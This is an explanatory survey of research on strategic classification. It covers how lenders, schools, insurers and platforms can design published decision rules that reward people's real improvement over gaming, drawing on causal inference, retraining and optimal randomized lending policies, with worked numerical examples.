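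Alon and colleagues give a general test for whether a rule can reward honest work instead of gaming. One type of individual can *imitate* another if it can use unapproved effort to get features at least as high as those the other gets from honest work. The rule then has to reward the imitator's own honest work at least as well as the work it could imitate. A suitable monotone rule exists if the decision maker can pick an approved profile for each type so that these requirements never form a contradictory loop. The proof constructs the rule by ranking the types according to whom they can imitate.

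Nonlinear rules can do far better than linear ones. For any number of types, Alon and colleagues construct a case where a linear rule can get only one type to stick to the approved action, while a nonlinear rule gets every type to do so. The nonlinear rule ranks the features by importance and bases each person's score mainly on the most important feature in which they reach 2 points.

Finding a rule that leads everyone to one specified profile is computationally easy. If any mix of approved actions is acceptable, finding a rule is still easy when the number of features is fixed. Sometimes no rule works for everyone, and the decision maker must look for one that works for as many people as possible. This is NP-hard for general monotone rules, even with two features, but easy for linear rules with any fixed number of features. A teacher who uses ordinary weighted grades may therefore reach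 fewer students than with a more general rule, but can feasibly compute the best weights.

### Effort that carries over

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to T rounds with the same individual, who has one unit of effort to spend in each round. Part of the effort carries over into later rounds, just as studying for one test, unlike copying answers, also helps with the next. The decision maker announces the rules for all rounds at the start, and the individual tries to get the highest total score.

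In their version of the classroom, cheating adds 3 marks to one piece of work and studying adds only 1 to each. In a single round, two thirds of a unit of cheating can replace a unit of studying, so no monotone scheme can make the student study. The result changes if there are several rounds, the two pieces of work count equally, and students forget nothing. A unit of studying then adds 1 to the grade in the current round and in every later round, while a unit of cheating adds 1.5 once. The student therefore studies in every round except the last, when knowledge has no further use and cheating is the better choice, as in the single-round case.

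If only a tenth of the studying carried over, studying would be worth 1 plus 0.1 for each later round, so it would match or beat cheating only while at least five rounds remained after the current one. Harris and colleagues show more generally that if one kind of effort accumulates faster than all the others, a rule can induce that effort in the early rounds, provided there are enough rounds in total.

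In this model too, if a series of monotone rules can induce a sequence of effort profiles, a series of linear rules can as well. When features rise in proportion to effort, a fast algorithm finds a nearly optimal series of rules.

These results assume that people value a mark in the final round as much as one in the first, and that the knowledge they carry over never fades. Harris and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the number of rounds and how much effort carries over. Repetition helps because the benefits of studying accumulate. If the benefits of gaming accumulated instead, more rounds would favour gaming.

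Impatience changes the picture considerably. In Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, people make a single effort k, between 0 and 1, and their skills then improve gradually. The decision maker measures how closely each person's skills match an ideal profile, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accepts them once the match reaches a threshold θ. Someone who has to wait H periods gets

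utility = 1/(1 + r)ᴴ − k,

where a higher r means more impatience. More effort shortens the wait, and people who start closer to the ideal improve faster.

Only people who start close enough to the threshold make any effort, and how close they must be depends heavily on r. With a threshold of 0.8 and an r of 0.1, which reduces the value of acceptance by about 9% for each period of waiting, the formula of Xie and colleagues implies that anyone who starts above about 0.05 will try. If acceptance loses half its value each period, only those who start above about 0.65 will try. A higher threshold requires more improvement from the people who try but makes more people give up, so an intermediate threshold produces the most total improvement. That threshold is lower for more impatient populations, and they improve less even when it is used.

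Xie and colleagues then let people fake their progress, and anyone the decision maker catches is never accepted. Anyone who appears to progress faster than the fastest honest improver is certain to be caught. If the threshold is high and nobody gets caught, people just below it cheat, because they have little to fake. With a moderate chance of detection, those nearest the threshold become honest, since they will soon qualify anyway, and only a band of people further down cheats. Above a certain chance of detection, nobody cheats.

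In another version, people partly slip back towards their starting point unless they make the maximum effort. Making an effort above 0.35 is then never worthwhile, and nobody gets close to the ideal profile unless they started near it. The exact figure depends on the equations for learning and forgetting, which Xie and colleagues adapted from a model of how opinions change. They tested the model using exam marks and credit scores as starting points, but simulated how people responded.

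### Ladders of promotion and relegation

Professional grades and credit products often form a ladder, with harder tests and larger rewards at each level. Two papers by the same three researchers study ladders on which a test can move people up, move them down or leave them where they are. Improvement and gaming raise the test result equally, but gaming takes less effort per point, so nobody would improve if there were only one test. Improvement has an advantage on a ladder because some of the skill carries over to the next test, while gaming has to be repeated every time.

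*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) compares someone who never games with someone who never improves. If the steps between levels are small enough, the person who never games spends most of their time near the top and earns more on average after subtracting effort. The person who never improves eventually loses all their skill. The guarantee fails if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or the rewards are very large.

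However, both people in this comparison follow a fixed habit and look only one test ahead. A short-sighted person who was free to choose would game every time, because gaming takes less effort on the day. The theorem shows which habit works out better in the long run, but not that people would adopt it. In a separate simulation, a learning algorithm searched for the best long-run behaviour and could end up improving more than gaming, especially when the steps were small.

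The second paper, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, lets people plan ahead. They keep a share γ of their skill from one period to the next and value the next period's rewards and costs at a share β of today's. A point of improvement costs c⁺ and a point of gaming costs c⁻. Nobody improves on any ladder if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻.

The left side is the long-run cost of improvement. If β and γ are both 0.8, a point gained today leaves 0.8 of a point next period. Not having to gain that part again is worth 0.64 of the original cost, so the effective cost of improvement is 0.36 of the original. Improvement becomes impossible to encourage only if gaming has a lower cost than that.

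Even above that limit, forgetting caps the skill people will build, because the more skill they have, the more they lose each period. The cap disappears if being at a higher level helps people learn, as when a teacher pays more attention to a student who did well in the last exam. Huang and colleagues call this the *leg-up effect* and assume that each level adds a constant amount δ of skill per period. They prove that a decision maker can then get people to reach any amount of skill through honest effort alone, if gaming costs enough and each promotion brings a large enough reward.

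The ladder's thresholds are δ/(1 − γ) apart, where δ is the skill each level adds per period (the leg-up effect) and γ is the share of skill people keep from one period to the next. If people forget 20% of their skill each period and each level adds 0.2 points, the thresholds are one point apart. Someone with 3 points of skill, three levels above the bottom, loses 0.6 points a period and gains 0.6 back, so they can stay there without further effort. If the thresholds were further apart, people would have to keep working just to hold their place, and if they were closer together, people could cheat their way up and gain the missing skill afterwards from the leg-up effect. With β and γ at 0.8, the proof requires gaming to cost at least 0.48 times as much as improvement.

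Reaching "any level" requires a ladder with as many rungs as necessary, each with a higher reward and more help than the one below. Few employers or lenders could offer that indefinitely. The decision maker also needs to know how patient and forgetful people are. Huang and colleagues simulated what happens when it misjudges these traits. They used credit scores as starting points and measured success by a combination of accuracy, skill and the cost of rewards.

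Overestimating how much skill people retain by 10% reduced the decision maker's success by 82%, and everyone ended up gaming. Overestimating their patience by 10% reduced success by 33%. Underestimating either by 10% reduced success by less than 1%, so a decision maker who is unsure should design the ladder for people who forget quickly and care little about the future.

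## How can a decision maker know which changes are real improvements?

The rules in the previous section reward useful effort only if the decision maker knows which effort is useful. A teacher can be fairly sure that studying helps students more than copying does, but a lender's records don't show whether borrowers would repay more often if they changed their features.

This is a question about causes. A *causal graph* represents one possible answer, with an arrow from A to B if changing A would change B. Suppose a lender records each applicant's debt and number of credit cards, and the true graph has three arrows:

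- debt → repayment
- steady income → repayment
- steady income → number of cards

Paying off debt lowers a borrower's monthly bills, which makes them more likely to repay the loan. The number of credit cards they have predicts repayment without affecting it, because people with a steady income have more cards and also repay more often. The lender doesn't record income, so it can't see that income explains the correlation.

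Suppose that among people with little debt, those with a steady income have three cards and a 90% chance of repaying, while everyone else has one card and a 70% chance. In the lender's records, people with three cards repay at a rate 20 percentage points higher than people with one. But if someone with an irregular income opens two more cards, their chance of repaying is still 70%. Statisticians call this an *intervention*, because the person sets the number of cards directly instead of letting income determine it. The correlation in the lender's records doesn't predict the result.

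The direction of causation also matters. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the example of a software company whose best engineers contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. The company's records could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

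### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average outcome after people respond to it, minus the average outcome before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement. To calculate it, a decision maker needs a counterfactual for each person, which is the outcome they would have with their new features, given the features they started with.

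A rule can encourage real improvement even if it rewards a feature that doesn't cause the outcome. A test mark doesn't cause knowledge, for example, but a rule that rewards high marks still produces knowledge if studying is the easiest way to get them. Miller and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever changing a causal feature together with a non-causal one is easier than changing the non-causal one alone. The decision maker therefore has to know both the causal graph and how hard the changes are to make.

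Their main result concerns a hypothetical method that always solves the following problem. Given data on a population and the cost of changing each feature, it finds a rule that produces improvement, or reports that no such rule exists. Anyone who had this method, and who knew which variables were linked but not the directions of the arrows, could use it to find the directions:

1. Pick two linked variables, such as contributions and skill.
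2. Call skill the outcome. Tell the method that changing contributions is free and that changing anything else costs more than any rule could make worthwhile.
3. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill. A rule can reward people for making that change, so the method must return a rule that produces improvement.
4. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions has no effect on skill. No rule can produce improvement, and the method must report this.
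5. Do the same for every other link.

The third step assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues prove this for a broad family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption can fail if a cause changes only how widely the effect varies, not its average.

Finding which way the arrows in a causal graph point is a standard problem in causal inference, and ordinary records generally don't contain enough information to solve it. So no method can always find good incentives from ordinary records and costs alone. Several earlier papers make the convenient assumption that larger improvements always cost more and that changes without any improvement are free. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result here, that a decision maker who knew such costs could infer the causes from them.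 For instance, in a simple linear model, a feature has no effect if raising and lowering it are both free.

These are "not hardness results per se", as Miller and colleagues put it. They don't show that the calculations are slow or that good rules are rare. The hypothetical method has to work for every outcome and every set of costs, while a real lender needs only one good rule and may already have sound reasons to think that paying off debt helps. The argument also leaves out experiments, such as publishing a new rule and watching what happens, which can reveal the direction of a causal arrow.

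### Trying out rules

*Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) studies what a decision maker can learn this way. In its model, an individual's outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise, and the decision, such as an insurance premium, is also a weighted sum. Some features that affect the outcome may be hidden. One action can change several features, and the effort it takes rises with the square of its size, so people respond in proportion to the weights in the rule.

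The decision maker may want to raise people's outcomes, to predict their outcomes accurately after they respond, or to recover the true causal effect of each feature. Shavit and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show how these aims can conflict. The insurer sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Only defensive driving and the licence reduce accidents, by one unit each. Buying a new car raises defensive driving by two units because people want to protect the car. Learning to ride a motorcycle lowers it by two units because it makes people more reckless. Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but buying a minivan doesn't make anyone drive more defensively.

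| Feature the insurer rewards | Change in safety among those who respond | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | +2 | Raising outcomes |
| Driving a minivan | 0 | Predicting accidents |
| Having a motorcycle licence | −1 | Recovering causal effects |

The insurer can raise average safety without understanding any of this. It measures average safety with no rule in place, then publishes one rule for each visible feature and records how much average safety changes. It can test all the rules at once on separate groups of customers. Shavit and colleagues prove that the changes in average safety are proportional to the weights of the best rule. Here the changes are 2, 0 and −1, so the insurer should reward car ownership and penalise motorcycle licences, even though a licence by itself prevents accidents. If the squares of the weights must add up to 1, this rule raises average safety by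 about 2.24, compared with 2 for rewarding car ownership alone.

Accurate prediction is harder. Errors come from misjudging people as they were before the rule and from misjudging the effect of their responses to it. A regression on old data addresses only the first source. Adjusting the rule by trial and error may never reach the most accurate rule, but Shavit and colleagues found a procedure that works if the old regression overestimates how much people's responses improve their outcomes. The decision maker can then reduce the weights that are too high. If the regression underestimates the effect, the decision maker has to raise the weights without knowing by how much.

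Shavit and colleagues' method for recovering the causal effects requires every feature that affects the outcome to be visible, so it doesn't apply to the insurance example. If two features nearly always move together in the old data, a regression can hardly separate their effects. The decision maker can publish a rule that gets people to change one feature more than the other, and run the regression on the new data.

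While a decision maker experiments with rules, its decisions are less accurate, and it has to wait for outcomes before it learns anything. Shavit and colleagues think their methods are better suited to short-term credit than to predicting long-term professional success.

### What retraining reveals

Many institutions regularly change their rules by refitting them to new data. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) asked whether this refitting could reveal the causal features without deliberate experiments. They describe a university whose records show that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them for the visit day. Cars then predict success less well, so the next regression gives them less weight. If the university rewards grades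 and students study more, their later success confirms that grades matter.

A decision maker can use applicants' responses to tell the two features apart. Suppose grades and cars have the same value x for every applicant in the old data, and success also equals x. Weights of 1 for grades and 0 for cars fit perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or one half each. Then some applicants raise the car feature to x + 1, and their success is still x. Only the weights of 1 for grades and 0 for cars fit both the old and the new data.

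By retraining, a decision maker learns the true effects of only the features that people change, so the rule can get stuck favoring a less effective one. Suppose everyone starts at zero on two features, and the true effects are 1 for feature A and 2 for feature B. Each person can raise one feature by one unit. If the first rule gives more weight to A, everyone raises A and gets an outcome of 1. Nobody has changed B, so any weight for B fits the data. A common convention is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which are 1 for A and 0 for B. The next group therefore raises A too, and the decision maker never learns that B has twice the effect.

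Bechavod and colleagues solve this by changing how the decision maker chooses among sets of weights that fit equally well. The decision maker picks one that puts a large weight on some feature that nobody has changed yet. This leads people to change each feature in turn, and with enough people in each group the estimates approach the true effects. The method is still an experiment, because it gives a large weight to a feature that may turn out to be useless.

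The changes also have to be real. If students get better marks by cheating, their knowledge stays the same, so marks look useless even if studying for them would have helped.

Retraining on people's responses is a central topic in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change the data they are about. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework in 2020, call a rule *stable* if it is still the best fit to the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik's refitted weight is stable, although committing to a lower one gives a smaller error. The weights of 1 and 0 in the example above are also stable, although they leave out the more important feature. So when retraining no longer changes the rule, the decision maker can't conclude that it has found the best rule or the true causes.

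*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a decision maker can still use retraining to learn how strongly its predictions influence outcomes. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 10 minutes of viewing. The platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts longer viewing, which adds half a minute for every minute predicted. If the platform starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains repeatedly, its predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. Each change is half the previous one, so after two rounds of retraining the platform can work out that each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. It can then subtract this effect to find the contribution of quality, which is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes.

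If each predicted minute added more than one minute of viewing, the predictions would never settle under ordinary retraining. Hardt proves that shrinking the predictions enough in each round makes them settle at values proportional to quality. This method separates quality from the platform's influence, but it doesn't identify which features of a video cause people to watch it. It also assumes that the relationship between features and quality stays the same when people change the features.

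### The published rule as an instrument

Bechavod and colleagues can use ordinary regression because, in their model, everything else that affects the outcome is unrelated to the features. That is unlikely in university admissions. A privileged background may raise both an applicant's school grades and their later college grades, in which case the regression's estimate of the effect of school grades will include some of the effect of background.

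Economists deal with this problem using an *instrumental variable*, which changes the feature, affects the outcome only through the feature, and is unrelated to the hidden factors. Harris, Ngo and colleagues pointed out in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) that a published rule can serve as one. The rule changes what applicants do, and in their model it affects college performance only through the features applicants present. The university can make the rule unrelated to applicants' backgrounds by varying it at random.

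Suppose each point of school grade adds half a point to the college grade. The advantaged applicants start with higher school grades, and their background also adds two points to their college grades. When the university raises the weight on school grades from 1 to 3, everyone studies enough to gain two points.

| Applicants | School grade, weight 1 | College grade, weight 1 | School grade, weight 3 | College grade, weight 3 |
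|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 5 | 4.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Disadvantaged | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Under either rule, applicants with school grades two points higher get college grades three points higher. That suggests an effect of 1.5, three times the true effect of 0.5. A regression on all the data together gives 1, still twice the true effect. The instrumental-variable estimate compares average grades under the two rules. Changing the rule raised average school grades by 2 and average college grades by 1, so the estimate is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Background can't distort this comparison because both rules applied to the same mix of applicants.

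With several features, the university has to vary the weights in as many independent ways as there are features. It can then use *two-stage least squares* to estimate how the weights affect each feature and the outcome, and calculate each feature's effect on the outcome from those estimates.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on a dataset of 1,000 students. They set up the simulation so that school grades affected college grades but scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, did not. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that every 100 SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, and more data didn't remove the error. The instrumental-variable estimate approached the correct value of zero over 5,000 rounds.

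The method works only if the rule affects the outcome solely through the features the decision maker observes. In the insurance example, rewarding car ownership also makes people drive more defensively. The insurer can't see this, so it would wrongly conclude that owning a car prevents accidents. Randomly varying the rule also fails if a more generous rule attracts a different mix of applicants. Harris and colleagues also assume that effects are linear and that applicants know the rule and respond optimally.

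These experiments and retraining schemes also assume that the decision maker observes everyone's outcome, which fits lending and admissions poorly. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, whereas an insurer sees the accidents of all its customers, whatever premium they pay.

### When both features and outcomes shift

Yes-or-no decisions bring a further complication, because people change their features just enough to reach the cutoff. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies how to make these decisions accurately when people's responses may change the outcome. As in the lending example, some causes of the outcome are visible, like debt, and others are hidden, like income. Other features, like the number of cards, don't affect the outcome but provide a clue about the hidden causes.

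When people respond to a decision rule, they can change both how many people have each set of features and how likely people with those features are to have a good outcome. If the lender uses only cards, many people move to three cards, and the repayment rate of people with three cards falls. If it uses only debt, and debt is unrelated to the hidden causes, many people move to low debt, but the repayment rate at each level of debt stays the same. The lender would then be safer using debt alone, but it would lose the information that cards give about income.

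Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore use both. Their algorithm predicts each person's new outcome from their new causal features and their original non-causal ones, so someone who opens two cards still counts as having one. It then retrains on people's responses, using an estimate of each person's original features. It also steers some people towards combinations of features that are rare in the data, to learn what outcomes follow.

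A test of the new algorithm used real records of credit-card fraud, with simulated responses and outcomes. After people responded, an ordinary classifier was 67% accurate, and one that treated every response as gaming was 78% accurate. The new algorithm reached 88%, partly because about 14% of people moved from a bad outcome to a good one. The decision maker has to tell the algorithm which features are causal. Accuracy fell gradually as more features were mislabeled, but even when all of them were, the algorithm did about as well as the classifier that treated every response as gaming, or better.

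### Does the old link survive?

Many models of improvement, including that of Tsirtsis and colleagues, avoid these difficulties by assuming that the link between features and outcome stays fixed when people respond to the decision rule. A lender can then use past repayment rates to predict repayment after applicants respond. The policies in the next two sections largely depend on this assumption.

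Shrivastava and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed link between features and outcomes on practical grounds. Without it, decision makers would have to divide features into causal and non-causal ones, and they often lack the knowledge to do so. The researchers leave models that separate real improvement from gaming to future work. But a lender that doesn't know whether opening credit cards causes people to repay has no particular reason to believe that people who open them will repay more often. The experiments don't test the assumption either, because they generate people's new outcomes from a fixed link.

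Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that the link holds if the rule uses only causal features and those features are unrelated to the hidden causes. To see why the second condition matters, suppose people with a steady income also find it easier to stay out of debt, which adds an arrow from income to debt. In the old data, everyone with little debt has a steady income and a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone with a lot of debt has an irregular income and a 60% chance. Paying off debt raises the chance of repaying by only ten points, so someone who does it goes from 60% to 70%, but the lender expects 90%. If the people who pay off their debt are as many as those who already had little, the repayment rate among people with little debt falls to 80%.

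The link between a feature and the outcome can also fail when people go beyond the range of the old data. In a spam-filtering experiment by Horowitz and Rosenfeld, increasing one causal feature improved the outcome up to a point and then made it worse. A classifier built on the assumption that every response was gaming encouraged people to go past that point, and about 7% of them moved from a good outcome to a bad one. Its estimated accuracy was 91%, but its actual accuracy was 84%. The causal algorithm reached about 93%.

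Changing one feature may affect others. Someone who pays off a loan with their emergency savings has less debt but also less protection against losing their job. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which studies rules that come with advice about what to change, represents such side effects with a causal graph of the features. Each arrow has a strength, so one can calculate the total effect of an action on every feature. The calculation is only as good as the graph, which the decision maker still has to obtain.

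A more cautious approach is to use only features that are known causes of the outcome. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, compared this with using every predictive feature. They trained both kinds of rule on old data and measured the error in their predicted probabilities after people responded. With causal features alone, the error has an upper limit that depends on how much hidden causes matter and how unpredictable the outcome is. With all the features, the error has no such limit, because people can change the non-causal features enough to make them thoroughly misleading. But those features also contain information about the hidden causes, so the cautious rule can be less accurate if people change little.

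In some cases the cautious rule can classify everyone correctly. Suppose people with at least five months' savings always repay, people with less than three never do, and repayment by those in between depends on factors the lender can't see. The lender requires five months. If everyone in between is willing to save up to two months more, they all reach five and repay. Anyone who starts with less than three months' savings either reaches five and repays, or stays below three and is correctly rejected. Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their simulations, the best rule gave less weight to a non-causal feature as people became willing to make larger changes to their features, and eventually gave it none.

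Both results assume that the causal features are unrelated to the hidden factors, as in Horowitz and Rosenfeld's theorem. If they are related, a lender can be right that debt affects repayment and still be wrong about how much paying it off will help. To find out, the lender needs to see what happens to people who pay off their debts because the rule gave them a reason to.

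## Which published policy earns the decision maker the most?

If the link between features and outcomes holds, everyone who moves to better features becomes a better borrower. A lender can profit from this by choosing its policy partly for the moves it will cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the policy with the highest utility for a decision maker in this position may randomly accept only some of the people who share the same features, and that finding the best policy can be very hard.

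### How a policy moves the population

For a policy π, the utility is

u(π) = the sum over all features x of P(x | π) × π(x) × [P(y = 1 | x) − γ].

This is the average gain per applicant from the lending example, with γ again the cost of a loan. P(x | π) is the share of the population that has features x after everyone has responded. To calculate it, the lender works out each person's best response and adds up the people who end up at x:

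P(x | π) = the sum of P(xᵢ) over all starting features xᵢ whose best response to π is x.

The policy therefore affects utility through both who gets accepted and how people change their features. Rejecting a profitable group can sometimes increase utility, because its members may move to features that are even more profitable. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' example, a grid of two features, the best policy accepts fewer combinations of features as moving gets easier. The accepted combinations all have high repayment rates, and people move to them.

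### Three groups of borrowers

The main example has three possible sets of features, called top, middle and bottom here. The cost of a loan, γ, is 0.1, so lending to any of the three groups is profitable. Moving down is free.

| Group | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying | Gain per accepted applicant | Cost of moving to the middle | Cost of moving to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
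| Middle | 40% | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.3 |
| Bottom | 50% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The next table compares four policies. The first column gives the chances of acceptance in the order top, middle, bottom.

| Policy | Who moves | Shares afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Nobody | 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.48 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Middle to top | 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.45 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Bottom to middle | 10%, 90%, 0% | 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63 |
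| 1, 0.7, 0 | Middle to top, bottom to middle | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.45 + 0.21 = 0.66 |

Accepting everyone gives people no reason to change. If the lender rejects only the bottom group, everyone in that group moves to the middle, and no other yes-or-no policy earns as much. The lender would also like the middle group to move to the top, but no yes-or-no policy produces both moves. If it rejects the middle group too, people at the bottom stay there, because moving to the top would cost them more than a loan is worth.

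Offering applicants in the middle a 70% chance of a loan produces both moves. Someone who starts there can keep that chance or pay 0.3 for a guaranteed loan. These options are equally good, so the applicant moves up under the paper's rule for ties. Someone at the bottom pays 0.3 for a 70% chance, for a net benefit of 0.4. Compared with the best yes-or-no policy, 40 in every 100 applicants are each worth 0.3 more to the lender, a gain of 12, but the lender turns away 15 applicants worth 0.6 each, a loss of 9. The lender's net gain is 3 per 100 applicants, or 0.03 each.

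The result doesn't depend on how people settle ties, since a chance of 69% would make everyone strictly prefer to move and still earn the lender about 0.657. But it does depend on moving up two steps costing four times as much as moving up one. If it cost only twice as much, 0.6, the lender could accept only the top group, everyone would move there, and utility would be 0.90 without any randomness.

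### What the best policy looks like

With three groups, there are few policies to compare, but finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove this by turning a logic problem similar to 3-SAT into a population of applicants. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of feature values, and the lender earns most by accepting exactly one of the two. Each condition becomes a group of applicants who can move only to feature values that would satisfy that condition. The lender earns the most possible only if every group can reach a feature value the lender accepts, so a method that always finds the best policy would also solve the logic problem.

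Whatever the costs are, if at least one group is profitable, some optimal policy always accepts people with the best outcome and rejects everyone whose chance of repaying is below γ. Costs are *outcome monotonic* if better outcomes cost more to reach, the same outcome costs more to reach from a lower start, and moving to a worse outcome is free. With such costs, some optimal policy never gives people with better outcomes a lower chance of acceptance. If a policy did, those people could move down for free to get the higher chance, and the lender would do at least as well by giving them that chance where they are.

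Without this condition, the best policy can look perverse. Tsirtsis and colleagues change the costs in their example so that nobody in the bottom group can move, while moving from the middle to the bottom costs 0.7. The lender can then get the highest utility, 0.60, by accepting the top and bottom groups and rejecting the middle. People in the middle move to the top. Rejecting people at the bottom wouldn't get them to improve, so the lender may as well accept them.

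The search becomes much narrower if costs are also *additive*, so that a long move costs the same as the short moves it consists of. Rank the profitable feature values from best to worst and give the best one a chance of 1. At each value below it, the lender needs to consider only two options:

- Give it the same chance as the value above. People there have no reason to move up, so Tsirtsis and colleagues call this *blocking*.
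- Lower the chance by exactly the cost of moving up one step, or to zero if that cost is larger. If the chance doesn't reach zero, people are indifferent and move up.

A smaller drop wouldn't make anyone move, so the lender would do at least as well by removing it. A larger drop is unnecessary because people already move when the drop equals the cost.

In the three-group example, suppose each step up costs 0.6, two steps cost 1.2, and the groups make up 10%, 80% and 10% of applicants. The decision maker has only four policies to compare.

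| Chances (top, middle, bottom) | Who moves | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Nobody | 0.600 |
| 1, 1, 0.4 | Bottom to middle | 0.630 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | Middle to top | 0.810 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | Middle to top | 0.822 |

The last policy uses randomness for a different purpose. Improving would take people at the bottom too much effort, but the lender still earns something by accepting 40% of them. If it accepted more of them, the middle group would move down, which takes no effort, instead of working to move up.

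Each additional profitable feature value doubles the number of policies to compare, so 20 values give more than 500,000 policies. In *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, a doctoral thesis that updates this work, Tsirtsis (2025) conjectures that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with additive, outcome monotonic costs. The problem resembles packing a bag with the most valuable items when each item's value depends on what else is in the bag.

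### Two ways to search

Tsirtsis and colleagues give an iterative algorithm that works for any costs. It starts by rejecting everyone, then takes the feature values one at a time, usually from best to worst. For each value, it tries only the chances of acceptance at which somebody's best response would change, and keeps the most profitable one. It stops when a full pass through the values brings no gain.

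In the original three-group example, the algorithm first sets the chance at the top to 1, which earns 0.45. For the middle, it compares chances of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, which would earn 0.45, 0.54, 0.66 and 0.63, and picks 0.7. No change at the bottom helps, and a second pass finds nothing better. The resulting policy is the best one in this example, but in general the algorithm guarantees only a *local optimum*, a policy that no change at a single feature value can improve, though changing two values at once might.

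The 2019 paper also said that the algorithm takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of feature values, m. The version that Tsirtsis and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2024 says only that the algorithm converges. Their argument supports only this weaker statement. Utility rises until the algorithm stops, so no policy can come up twice, and if costs are multiples of some common unit, the number of possible policies is finite. The original proof puts that number at mᴸ, where L is the number of possible chances at each feature value, but the correct count is Lᵐ, which grows exponentially with m. The algorithm therefore always stops, but the proof doesn't rule out that it could take extremely long.

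For additive, outcome monotonic costs, a faster method uses *dynamic programming*, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. It starts near the worst profitable feature value and works upwards. At each value, it compares blocking with lowering the chance, and stores the best choices for all the values below. When it evaluates blocking further up, it can attach a stored solution instead of working it out again.

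The stored solutions sometimes need adjusting. Each one assumes a certain chance at its highest value, and if the actual chance is 0.6 lower, the algorithm subtracts 0.6 from every chance in the solution. The differences between neighbouring values stay the same, so most people would still make the same moves. But some chances may fall below zero, and the algorithm replaces those with the last chance that didn't. This can change somebody's best response, so the algorithm then has to run another round for that part of the policy.

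Each round takes a number of operations proportional to m³, and there are at most m rounds, so the total grows no faster than m⁴. In simulations, the method rarely needed more than two rounds. The method is a heuristic, and Tsirtsis and colleagues have no proof that its policies are always close to the best.

### Simulated applicants and real credit data

Both versions of the paper test the algorithms on artificial populations with a single feature, and the thesis repeats each test 100 times. γ was 0.3, and each feature value had a random chance of repayment between 0 and 1. With additive, outcome monotonic costs, the dynamic programming method earned almost as much as a search through every policy. It was faster than the iterative algorithm and consistently earned more. With arbitrary costs, the iterative algorithm did about as well as the best simple cutoff. A cutoff that ignored people's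 responses did poorly in both cases.

A larger test used records of 30,000 credit card holders, with default in the following month as the outcome. Tsirtsis and colleagues sorted people into 100 clusters by their financial features, then combined the clusters with marital status, age group and education, which gave 3,200 possible feature values. Grouping people this way lowered the best model's accuracy only from 80.6% to 80.5%. They set γ at 0.85, so that a lender who ignored how people respond to its policy would accept half the population.

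The cost of a move was α times the largest change in any financial feature, measured as the share of the population overtaken. When α was 10, changing a feature by more than ten percentile points cost more than acceptance was worth. The limit was about 30 points when α was 3.3, and there was no limit when α was 1. Nobody could change their age, marital status or education, or erase late payments.

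The iterative algorithm's policy earned more than the best cutoff at each level of difficulty, and its relative advantage was greatest when features were hard to change. It also accepted more people than the policy that ignored how people would respond, because so many moved to better features. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from randomness. The algorithm could set a separate chance of acceptance for each of the 3,200 feature values, while its competitors had to accept everyone above a single cutoff. A yes-or-no policy that isn't a cutoff, like the one that rejects only the middle group, might have achieved some of the same gain.

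### Few features, known costs and a fixed link

The algorithms need a short list of possible combinations of feature values. Three features with ten levels each give 1,000 combinations, but six give a million. One pass of the iterative algorithm takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of combinations, so going from three features to six would multiply the work per pass by a billion. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that many institutions already summarise people with a few numbers, and that a person can more easily review a small policy before using it. But a lender might not want to publish 3,200 chances of acceptance, and the thesis also studies lenders that instead tell rejected applicants what to change.

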